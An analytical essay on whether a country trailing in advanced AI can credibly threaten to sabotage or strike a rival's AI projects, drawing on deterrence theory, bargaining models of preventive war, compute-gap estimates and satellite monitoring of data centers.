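# Credibility of retaliation against a rival that is ahead in advanced AI

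## What makes a trailing state's threat credible

A state that falls behind a rival in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may try to slow the rival down by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, attack the data centers that house them, or cut off goods it needs. Such a threat is credible if the rival expects the trailing state to carry it out, because doing so would serve the trailing state's interests when the time came.

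In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI, so the practical question is which Chinese threats the United States would believe. The same reasoning applies if the roles are reversed, or if Russia or a smaller state is behind, though some of the answers change.

### Kinds of threat

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling drew the basic distinction between deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a rival from starting something, and compellence, his term for using a threat to make a rival stop or undo something. Schelling thought compellence was harder. A state trying to deter can announce what it will retaliate against and then wait, for years if necessary, for the rival to decide whether to act. Compelling a rival requires setting a deadline, often means doing damage before winning any concession, and asks the rival to back down publicly.

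AI development blurs the distinction between deterrence and compellence because the work is already under way. A threat to respond if American labs start a training run above a certain size is deterrence, while a demand that they switch off a system they already run is compellence. In the many cases between these, the trailing state believes it is deterring, but the leader feels compelled because it has already ordered chips and committed money.

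In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial, which threatens to make the rival's effort fail, from punishment, which threatens to inflict harm that outweighs the effort's benefits. Wrecking a training run would be denial, and halting mineral exports in response to one would be punishment. Snyder observed that a target judges a denial threat mainly by the threatener's capabilities and a punishment threat mainly by the threatener's intentions. Successful sabotage gives the trailing state time, which it wants in any case, while punishment after the rival has proceeded gains it little except a reputation for keeping its word. A denial threat is therefore easier to believe, provided the state has the means to carry it out. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, relies mainly on denial, since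 rivals would respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.

The credibility of a threat also depends on whether the attack would be preemptive or preventive. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Schelling analyzed the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): two states can each strike out of fear that the other is about to. A preventive attack is made now because the attacker expects the balance of power to be worse later. Bombing a data center where a rival is training a stronger model would almost always be preventive, because the unfinished model poses no immediate threat. It would be preemptive only if the trailing state thought the leader was about to use its AI, for example to disable the trailing state's nuclear forces. A preventive attacker can usually wait another month, and striking would bring immediate harmful consequences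 to avert a danger that is still only a forecast, so the leader has some reason to expect delay.

### Two conditions

The trailing state's decision and the leader's decision are separate, and each has its own arithmetic. The trailing state carries out its threat if

s × B > C

where s is the chance that the attack works, B is the value to the trailing state of the delay it wins, and C is the expected cost, including whatever the leader does in answer. This is the execution condition. The leader holds back if

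r × H > G

where r is the leader's estimate of the chance that its rival will carry out the threat, H is the harm the leader would suffer, and G is what it gains by going on. This is the restraint condition. It is a compressed form of the calculation Snyder attributed to a would-be aggressor, who weighs the value of the objective against the likely responses and their costs.

A threat can meet one condition but fail the other. The numbers below are illustrative, and the leader's gain G is 40 throughout.

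| Threat | s × B against C | Does the trailing state act? | r × H against G | Does the leader hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a training run | 0.5 × 10 = 5, against 2 | Yes | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, against 40 | No |
| Nuclear strike on data centers | 0.9 × 80 = 72, against 1,000 | No | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, against 40 | Yes |
| Conventional strike on much of the leader's compute | 0.6 × 80 = 48, against 30 | Yes | 0.7 × 70 = 49, against 40 | Yes |

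A threat of covert sabotage is credible but does not deter the leader. Sabotage has little downside for the trailing state, so it follows through, as the leader fully expects. But the leader loses much less from the sabotage than it gains by continuing, so it repairs the damage and carries on.

The nuclear threat has the opposite fault. Carrying it out would be ruinous for the trailing state, but the harm would be so great that the leader holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above 4%. The threat is fragile because a leader that considers how ruinous retaliation would be for its rival may put the chance at 1% and go ahead. Schelling's remedy was "the threat that leaves something to chance." Instead of claiming that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, a state can take steps that might escalate into one, so the leader has to fear an accident as well as a decision.

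Only the conventional strike passes both tests here, and only narrowly. The leader can influence its rival's decision. If it promised a counterattack that raised C from 30 to 50, the trailing state would no longer act.

The two conditions are linked by r, the leader's guess at whether s × B exceeds C. The leader cannot observe those quantities directly, and the trailing state may be unable to prove them. Suppose the trailing state has secret access to an American lab's networks. The access raises s, but revealing it would let the Americans close it, whereas a state can parade missiles without losing them. Covert means are therefore likely to leave r too low, and the leader may dismiss a threat that its rival is ready to carry out and so provoke the attack.

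Higher stakes make a threat easier to believe, but they also give the leader more reason to defy it. If the lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so, then both B and G would be enormous. A denial threat partly avoids this problem because the harm it does is the loss of the gain itself, so H grows with G. The harm from a punishment such as a trade embargo is fixed, so it shrinks relative to G as the stakes rise.

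Schelling pointed out that every threat needs a matching assurance. The restraint condition as written holds only if the leader will be safe once it stops. If the leader thinks it might be attacked anyway, with probability r₀, it holds back only if (r − r₀) × H > G, because it could pause its program and still lose its data centers.

A modest real case came in 2026, when Iran's military, during its war with the United States, publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That 5% is a crude outside estimate of r × H for a building in the region, since premiums also include the insurer's margin and cover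 every kind of war damage. In the paper's financial model, a long war would move the UAE from first to sixth of ten countries as a place to build a data center, with returns 7.8% below those in the United States. Losses on that scale could send investors elsewhere, but they would do little to reduce the American lead, because a developer that gives up on Abu Dhabi can build in Texas.

### Who trails whom, and by how much

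Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models cluster between six and nine months. Dan Wang gives that range in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026. TIME reported an average lag of seven months, using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. The gap may be at the upper end of the range or moving toward it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months and cites pressure from American export controls on chips and from a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

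Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. This compares open models with closed ones, and only indirectly compares countries.

The gap in compute, the chips and data centers on which companies train and run AI, is much wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI derived the shares from customs records and included the chips China makes itself. The ratio of roughly seven to one agrees with Wang's. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought.

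China's share of AI compute looks even smaller when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies, and over 70% to five American cloud and internet companies. That count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an April 2026 median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median figure would raise the Chinese share to 7% or 8%.

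These numbers are newer than those in much of the policy literature. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for instance, take their headline figure from May 2025 data, when the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave China 15% at that date. The older figure covers computing clusters and the newer one covers chips, so the fall from 15% to 10% does not necessarily mean that China lost ground.

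Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that interval is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

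Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that comes near Colossus 2. The gap is not about to close. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

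National totals can be misleading, however. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Barath Harithas argues that China does not need parity, only enough compute in one place for one lab to match the Americans. Working from projections for the end of 2025, he expected China to manage clusters of 100,000 chips and to keep pace as American clusters grew to several times that size. Horinger supports the first expectation but not the second. It has about 113,000 working AI chips, but they are weaker than Nvidia's and the frontier has moved far beyond 100,000. Parrack's comparison of individual labs shows a smaller gap than the national ratio, with a leading American lab ahead of a Chinese counterpart by about 3.5 to one.

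### What the gap does to the two conditions

Sabotage that wiped out a lead of six to nine months in models would have limited value, because the leader's compute advantage would help it pull ahead again. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives a lab about 1.9 times the research speed, because research parallelizes imperfectly. Suppose sabotage set an American lab back six months, level with its Chinese counterpart, but left its chips intact. At 1.9 times the speed, the lab would regain a six-month lead in about seven months; regaining a nine-month lead would take ten. B is therefore modest for an attack on a model or a training run. It is larger for an attack that destroys hardware, but that kind of attack is also the most likely to provoke a violent response and a high C.

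Theft lowers B further, because a trailing state that can steal its rival's progress has less reason to bomb the rival. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or research secrets, and judges that American labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state. Better security at those labs would protect the lead but would also remove one of China's easier alternatives to an attack.

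A state whose models are months behind its rival's is not necessarily weak in cyberattack. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. It failed to do the same against Chrome, and a browser is a far easier target than a guarded data center. Still, whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker's tools can do against the defender's weak points, and a nine-month lag in general capability is a poor measure of that.

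### The order of the steps

Anyone judging such a threat does best to take the questions in sequence, because each estimate enters the next.

1. Establish what the lead is worth. This sets B for the trailing state and G for the leader. If the lead brings only ordinary commercial advantage, no costly attack would pay and the inquiry can stop.
2. Ask whether the trailing state could see the dangerous advance in time, and whether it can name a line that both sides would recognize. It cannot respond to an event that it learns of a year late.
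3. Estimate what an attack would achieve: the chance s that it works, and the length of the delay, which may be much shorter than the time the leader needs for full repairs.
4. Work out which exchanges of losses, meaning rounds of attack and counterattack, the trailing state can afford. Economic pressure belongs here alongside force, since it carries a different C. Past attacks on rivals' weapons programs offer a check on the figures.
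5. Judge how the leader would answer. The answer adds to C, so the execution condition has to be worked through again, and only then is there a sound basis for r.
6. Compare the result with the deals on offer. Both conditions measure fighting against doing nothing, and a trailing state that can bargain for a share of the gains, or for limits on the leader, may have something better than either.

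## Deciding whether the rival's lead is worth fighting over

Most states have richer or more advanced rivals and never go to war over the gap. Falling behind in AI gives a state reason to fight only if it expects the leader to become too strong to be held to any promise. B, the value of delaying the leader, therefore depends mostly on how far and how fast the balance of power will shift.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

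In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. If two states contest a province and each has an even chance of winning, dividing it equally gives each what it could expect from a war, without the destruction. Leaders sometimes misjudge each other and miss such a settlement, because each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has a motive to exaggerate both. Fearon showed that two states can also fight when they agree exactly about who is stronger now and who will be stronger in ten years. The cause is then a commitment problem. The rising state would gladly promise to stay generous, but once it is stronger it will have the power and the motive to break its promise.

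Robert Powell, another American political scientist, generalized the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which traced several apparently separate explanations of war to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. A state that expects to decline can use its present strength by fighting now. To dissuade it, the rising state has to offer something as good as fighting, but it can hand over only what exists today, which is too little if the decline is steep enough.

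In the main case, China is the declining state. Its forces may be growing, but its chance of winning a conflict falls if American AI improves faster than Chinese AI.

### The condition for an attack

A small model in the style of Fearon and Powell makes the argument precise. Two states share a prize, such as influence over East Asia, that is worth 1 in every period. The declining state wins a war with probability p₁ if it fights now and p₂ if it fights later, and if it wins, it keeps the whole prize for good. War lowers its payoff by c in every period, and it values a payoff in the next period at δ times a payoff today. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), fighting now is worth (p₁ − c)/(1 − δ).

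If the state waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state has its new strength and makes the offers. It offers just enough to make a war pointless, which is p₂ − c per period, or nothing if the other side could no longer gain by fighting. The declining state therefore attacks if

(p₁ − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ × max(p₂ − c, 0)/(1 − δ)

On the right-hand side, the rising state gives up everything for one period. That is the most it can offer, so when the condition holds, no offer can prevent the war. The cases below all use p₁ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

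| Case | c | p₂ | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4/0.1 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.4/0.1 = 4 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.35/0.1 = 4.15 | No |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | No |

A declining state has reason to fight when the shift in power is large and war would destroy little, because it will have nothing to bargain with next period, and one good period cannot make up for losing all the later ones. If the shift is small, a concession today covers the loss. The prospect of a very destructive war, such as a nuclear one, restrains the state even when it will decline just as far and end up with nothing, because fighting would destroy almost everything it could win.

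The small-shift case is close to the threshold for war. At c = 0.1, that threshold is a p₂ of about 0.43, so a fall of seven percentage points in the chance of winning would be enough. At any c of 0.4 or more, no shift causes an attack, however large. A state whose chance of success is already below 20% never attacks at c = 0.1. This includes most small countries, which could lose a great deal to a dominant AI power but can do little about it.

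The speed of the shift in power matters as much as its size. A period in the model is the time the shift takes. If it took a tenth as long, δ would rise to about 0.99, and one period of concessions would be worth far less relative to the future losses they were meant to offset. In the costly-war case, fighting would then be worth 0.05/0.01 = 5, compared with 1 for the concessions, so the state would attack after all. Nuclear costs reliably restrain the state only when c exceeds p₁, which makes war worse than losing everything. An all-out nuclear exchange surely meets that condition, but a limited strike on data centers might not, because it carries only some chance of escalating to one.

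The model describes a war for the whole prize, but most threats against AI projects involve sabotage or limited strikes. For these threats, p₁ is better read as the chance that the attack roughly preserves the balance of power.

### Would an AI lead shift power that far?

The argument that it would relies on AI speeding up its own development. It usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence. AI systems would improve the algorithms and chips behind their successors, which would improve the next generation faster still. They see early signs of this in the coding agents that AI companies already rely on. They also cite a 2023 survey of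 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance of very rapid progress once AI outperformed people at most tasks, with technology possibly advancing more than ten times as fast within five years.

If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, a lead of six to nine months would equal five to seven and a half years of progress at today's rate, so a gap that looks modest now could matter much more later. An article in AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, argues that fully autonomous AI research is the most plausible path to dominance, and that rivals would treat one state's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. On this view, American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

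Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that anyone who wants the United States to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage has to accept that China, if it cares about survival and reasons the same way, would see an American victory as intolerable. An American government cannot consistently believe that winning is worth any risk to itself and also expect its rival to do nothing.

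A better model, however, does not by itself give a state more power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and examines what would follow. It concludes that neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building it. The state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and sometimes this would prove unworkable. CNAS proposes five ways in which AGI could alter the balance: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Some of these, such as losing control of its own AI, could weaken the leading state.

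Fearon is skeptical on similar grounds in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. AGI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but someone still has to build the factories, make thousands of small production decisions and train the forces that will use it. These steps involve people and agencies with conflicting interests, and more intelligence does not remove the conflict. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that enemies adapt, so even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories in a major war.

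These objections are more about how fast the shift happens than how large it eventually becomes. Slow conversion gives the leader many chances to make concessions and the trailing state more time to catch up. But the objections are weaker if AI can also do much of the work of conversion, from engineering to procurement, and the argument about nuclear weapons now depends on whether it can.

### Whether nuclear forces would survive it

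Before nuclear weapons, a state could threaten an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear state can destroy the cities without winning a battle, so a weaker country can be safe from conquest by a much stronger one. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions. States bid by accepting risks of nuclear war, and a state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

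If that remains true, an American AI lead cannot reduce China's p₂ very far on questions of national survival. Fearon argues that to escape this limit, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them, and that AGI is unlikely to deliver either. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. No computer, however capable, could reliably estimate its chance of success. The target also has cheap ways to make the strike harder, including decoys, random movement and communications isolated from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means.

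Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI may help an attacker find launchers, interfere with command systems and intercept missiles. But leaders would need extraordinary confidence in all three capabilities before they risked their own cities by attacking.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case on the other side, arguing that the expense of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can add more than its rival can afford to stop. But much of the price of military hardware pays for engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI could take over. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and producing such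 hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader could then build surveillance and missile defenses faster than its rival could add weapons. In a longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to do this after gaining a sufficient AI lead. (A counterforce strike targets the enemy's military forces, here its nuclear weapons.) The AI would not have to be superintelligent.

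A tenfold saving would bring Pimpale's $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but in the example where defense becomes the better buy, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall. As evidence for large savings, Pimpale cites the accounts of two American launch companies, which devote between about half and 70% of their spending to research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, citing satellite components that sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, but that forecast is less certain than the one about automated design.

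The timing is a bigger difficulty. Two to five years is several times the present American lead. Unless the lead widened, China would match the AI the Americans started with long before the Americans finished building, and could use it to hide its forces better and add to them more cheaply. Pimpale answers that a lead may compound, since better AI speeds up AI research, and that the side with better AI would also adapt faster to the other's countermeasures. The nuclear argument therefore depends on rapid self-improvement, because without it the trailing state has time to repair its deterrent.

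Fearon's point about testing would also still hold if hardware were cheap, because a larger system has more parts that might fail when it is needed. According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI will probably speed up the old contest between hiding weapons and finding them, but not end it. AI could run decoys and feed false data to an enemy's sensors as readily as it could search for submarines. Any advantage might be short-lived and hard to recognize while it lasted.

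A lead of under a year looks too short to threaten a large and well-run nuclear force. A lead of several years that was still growing might threaten one, although the leader would find it hard to be sure. Smaller arsenals, and the forces of states that depend on someone else's AI, look more vulnerable. Pimpale treats Russia mainly as a potential target, because it has no significant AI industry and would probably rely on open models that are years behind. Russia's large forces give it some protection, but it would have trouble keeping up in a long contest of measures and countermeasures.

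The argument over survival also leaves out lesser prizes. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might take or hold territory that its rival does not consider vital, and he gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help the attacker. If the United States had the AI lead, the same advantages could take away China's military options there. Chinese leaders who were sure they would survive American superintelligence might still conclude that they were about to lose Taiwan for good. Taiwan is a smaller prize than survival, but p₂ could fall much further in a contest over it.

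Trouble can start even if a deterrent hasn't failed. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more that a crisis could set off the mutual fear of attack that Schelling described. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning of attack, and to do so well before any rival could disarm them. Pimpale also points out that sabotaging the leader's AI would work only if the trailing state did it before the gap became overwhelming.

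### How likely a preventive attack is

The most systematic assessment is Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They identify four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in *Import AI 430* (2025), an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Each variable has a counterpart in the model.

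The size and speed of the expected shift in power correspond to the gap between p₁ and p₂ and the time it takes to open. Pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages to arrive quickly, and expect whoever is first to stay ahead. On Clark's reading of the argument, a trailing state can believe it still has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces.

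Burdette and Demelash also ask how effective the available attacks would be. A state that could only delay its rival briefly would gain little. They suggest that the leader can lower an attack's odds of success by spreading its AI work over dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that no attack on a few sites could stop it. This reduces p₁ in the model and s in the execution condition.

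One risk of a limited attack is that it turns into a general war. According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without a general war. They would need both beliefs, because a war that destroyed their state would cause the very outcome they were trying to prevent.

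The last variable is how far leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, because they expect war, or extortionate demands once the rival is stronger. The model assumes the worst case, in which the rising state takes everything it can. Suppose instead that the trailing state, facing a large shift in power and a war with small losses, expected to keep 0.35 of the prize in each later period. Waiting would then be worth up to 4.15, more than the 4 it could get by fighting, so it would wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that the leading state might prevent a war merely by making its rivals more confident that it would not trample them.

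Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that judgment. Opinion varies widely, and *Demonstrating Restraint* places the MAIM proposal at the high extreme. No state has yet faced this decision, so neither the high nor the low estimates can be checked against past cases. But the conditions for an attack are demanding. The trailing state has to expect a large, fast and lasting shift, have a means of stopping it, think it can bear the consequences, and expect the leader to abuse its position, and doubt about any one of these is a reason to wait.

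Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the main case, that would make the leader the more likely attacker. The reason may be that a monopolist whose rival is catching up is in decline but still strong enough to fight. In the model, if a monopolist's p₁ is 0.9, its p₂ falls to 0.5 as the rival catches up, and c is 0.45, the cost that restrained the trailing state in the table, then fighting is worth 4.5 and waiting at most 1.45. A rival with secure nuclear forces would make c much higher, so the result is more worrying for countries without them.

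The same reasoning applies if China takes the lead. CNAS advises the United States to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The United States could then steal the technology instead of carrying out a threat to attack Chinese AI projects, as China can now do with American projects.

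### What Chinese leaders believe

Nobody can observe p₂, which is a forecast about the effects of unfinished technology. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could estimate it at 0.45 and 0.1. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the RAND and Perry World House volume, argues that the actual pace of progress toward AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect from it. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear forces, a frightened government might attack anyway.

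This makes Chinese beliefs central to the main case. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into separate claims. The others rest on the claim that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If Chinese leaders do not expect that, they lack that reason to run the risks of sabotage, even if American strategists think they should expect it.

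The available evidence suggests they do not expect it yet. CNAS considered four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. It found that none fit on its own, and it describes China's position as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy, but it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never become one. Rendall and colleagues, writing in the fall of 2026, likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

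Official policy fits that reading. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A government that expected a single breakthrough to settle the balance of power would probably care less about spreading existing models to factories and hospitals.

Mueller describes a strategy that would explain this. China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results through espionage and other means, and count on putting them to better use. Attacking American labs would then delay the research that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. In the model, a government that thought this way would expect p₂ to stay close to p₁.

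This evidence has limits. Plans and speeches show what a government wants to encourage, and leaders who privately feared American superintelligence might see no benefit in saying so while they were behind. China could also promote adoption while running a smaller, quieter effort to reach AGI. CNAS's "yet" matters too, because beliefs can change much faster than a country's stock of chips. An American model that visibly defeated Chinese cyber defenses, for example, could persuade Beijing more than years of forecasts would.

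For now, though, the United States would find it hard to believe an explicit Chinese threat to attack American AI projects if the threat rested on fear of a decisive strategic advantage. It would have to suppose that Beijing was ready to risk a major war over a danger that Chinese policy barely reflects. This keeps r low. If Chinese leaders later changed their minds, Washington might still discount their threats because of their earlier views.

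American rhetoric may help to change their minds. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation to Congress for a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that believing AGI brings decisive advantage is itself an incentive for preventive war. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces when its rival is already insecure. But Mueller concedes that the US government has relatively little influence over such claims, since AI companies attract investment by promising that their products will transform the world.

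## Seeing the rival's advance in time and setting a line

If Chinese leaders came to fear American superintelligence and wanted to deter it, they would have to notice that an American project was getting dangerously close while they could still act. The United States would also have to know what would bring a response.

### What a rival can see from outside

Large data centers are hard to hide, and outsiders can learn a lot about them from satellite images and public records. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025, so anyone watching had about 20 months' notice. The analysts took colored smears in images of the building's cooling towers, left by moving fans, as one sign that it was running. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above some of its towers but none above a neighboring building, which still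 had a crane over it. They concluded that the neighboring building was not yet at full capacity.

Frontier data centers can be identified by their cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips. Their estimate is based on a single test of an image classifier, which found every data center above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

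A state that tried to hide a site could probably hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Watching the power grid might not expose a secret site either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

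In the main case, hidden data centers are a smaller problem than not knowing what a data center is used for. American developers file permits and publicize their biggest projects, and satellite images offer an independent check on both, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But labs often rent their computing power, sometimes under confidential agreements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a flawless analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it. From outside, a building also looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A power meter could help distinguish the two. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter on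 the facility's supply caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. But a foreign government would need permission or a break-in to install one, and it still would not learn what the model could do.

### What stays inside the laboratory

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM focuses too much on compute, chips and data centers. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, and they are far harder to watch. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after developing it with much less money and hardware than American labs were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. They found out when DeepSeek published the model, but a lab that kept a comparable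 advance secret would not give its rivals that notice.

The last steps toward a dangerous capability might also need little hardware. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) contrast large training runs, which are relatively easy to notice and sabotage, with post-training, further training that improves an existing model. If a small amount of post-training were enough to reach the capability, rivals might get no early warning. Automated research would be similarly hard to spot, because AI systems can do it on chips that served customers the day before.

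A government can also misread good intelligence. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's analysis of MAIM, Oscar Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence could therefore follow American work closely and still not see where it was leading. Delaney nevertheless thinks China would probably notice in time if the decisive advance took months or years, and he would find a sudden jump surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

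Spies and hackers could supply much of what satellites miss. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American labs is lax and an open society is easier to penetrate. If the United States were behind, it could study the models that Chinese companies publish, but their labs would be harder to infiltrate. A smaller state can buy satellite images and test public models, so it could follow the construction race fairly well even if it couldn't see inside the labs.

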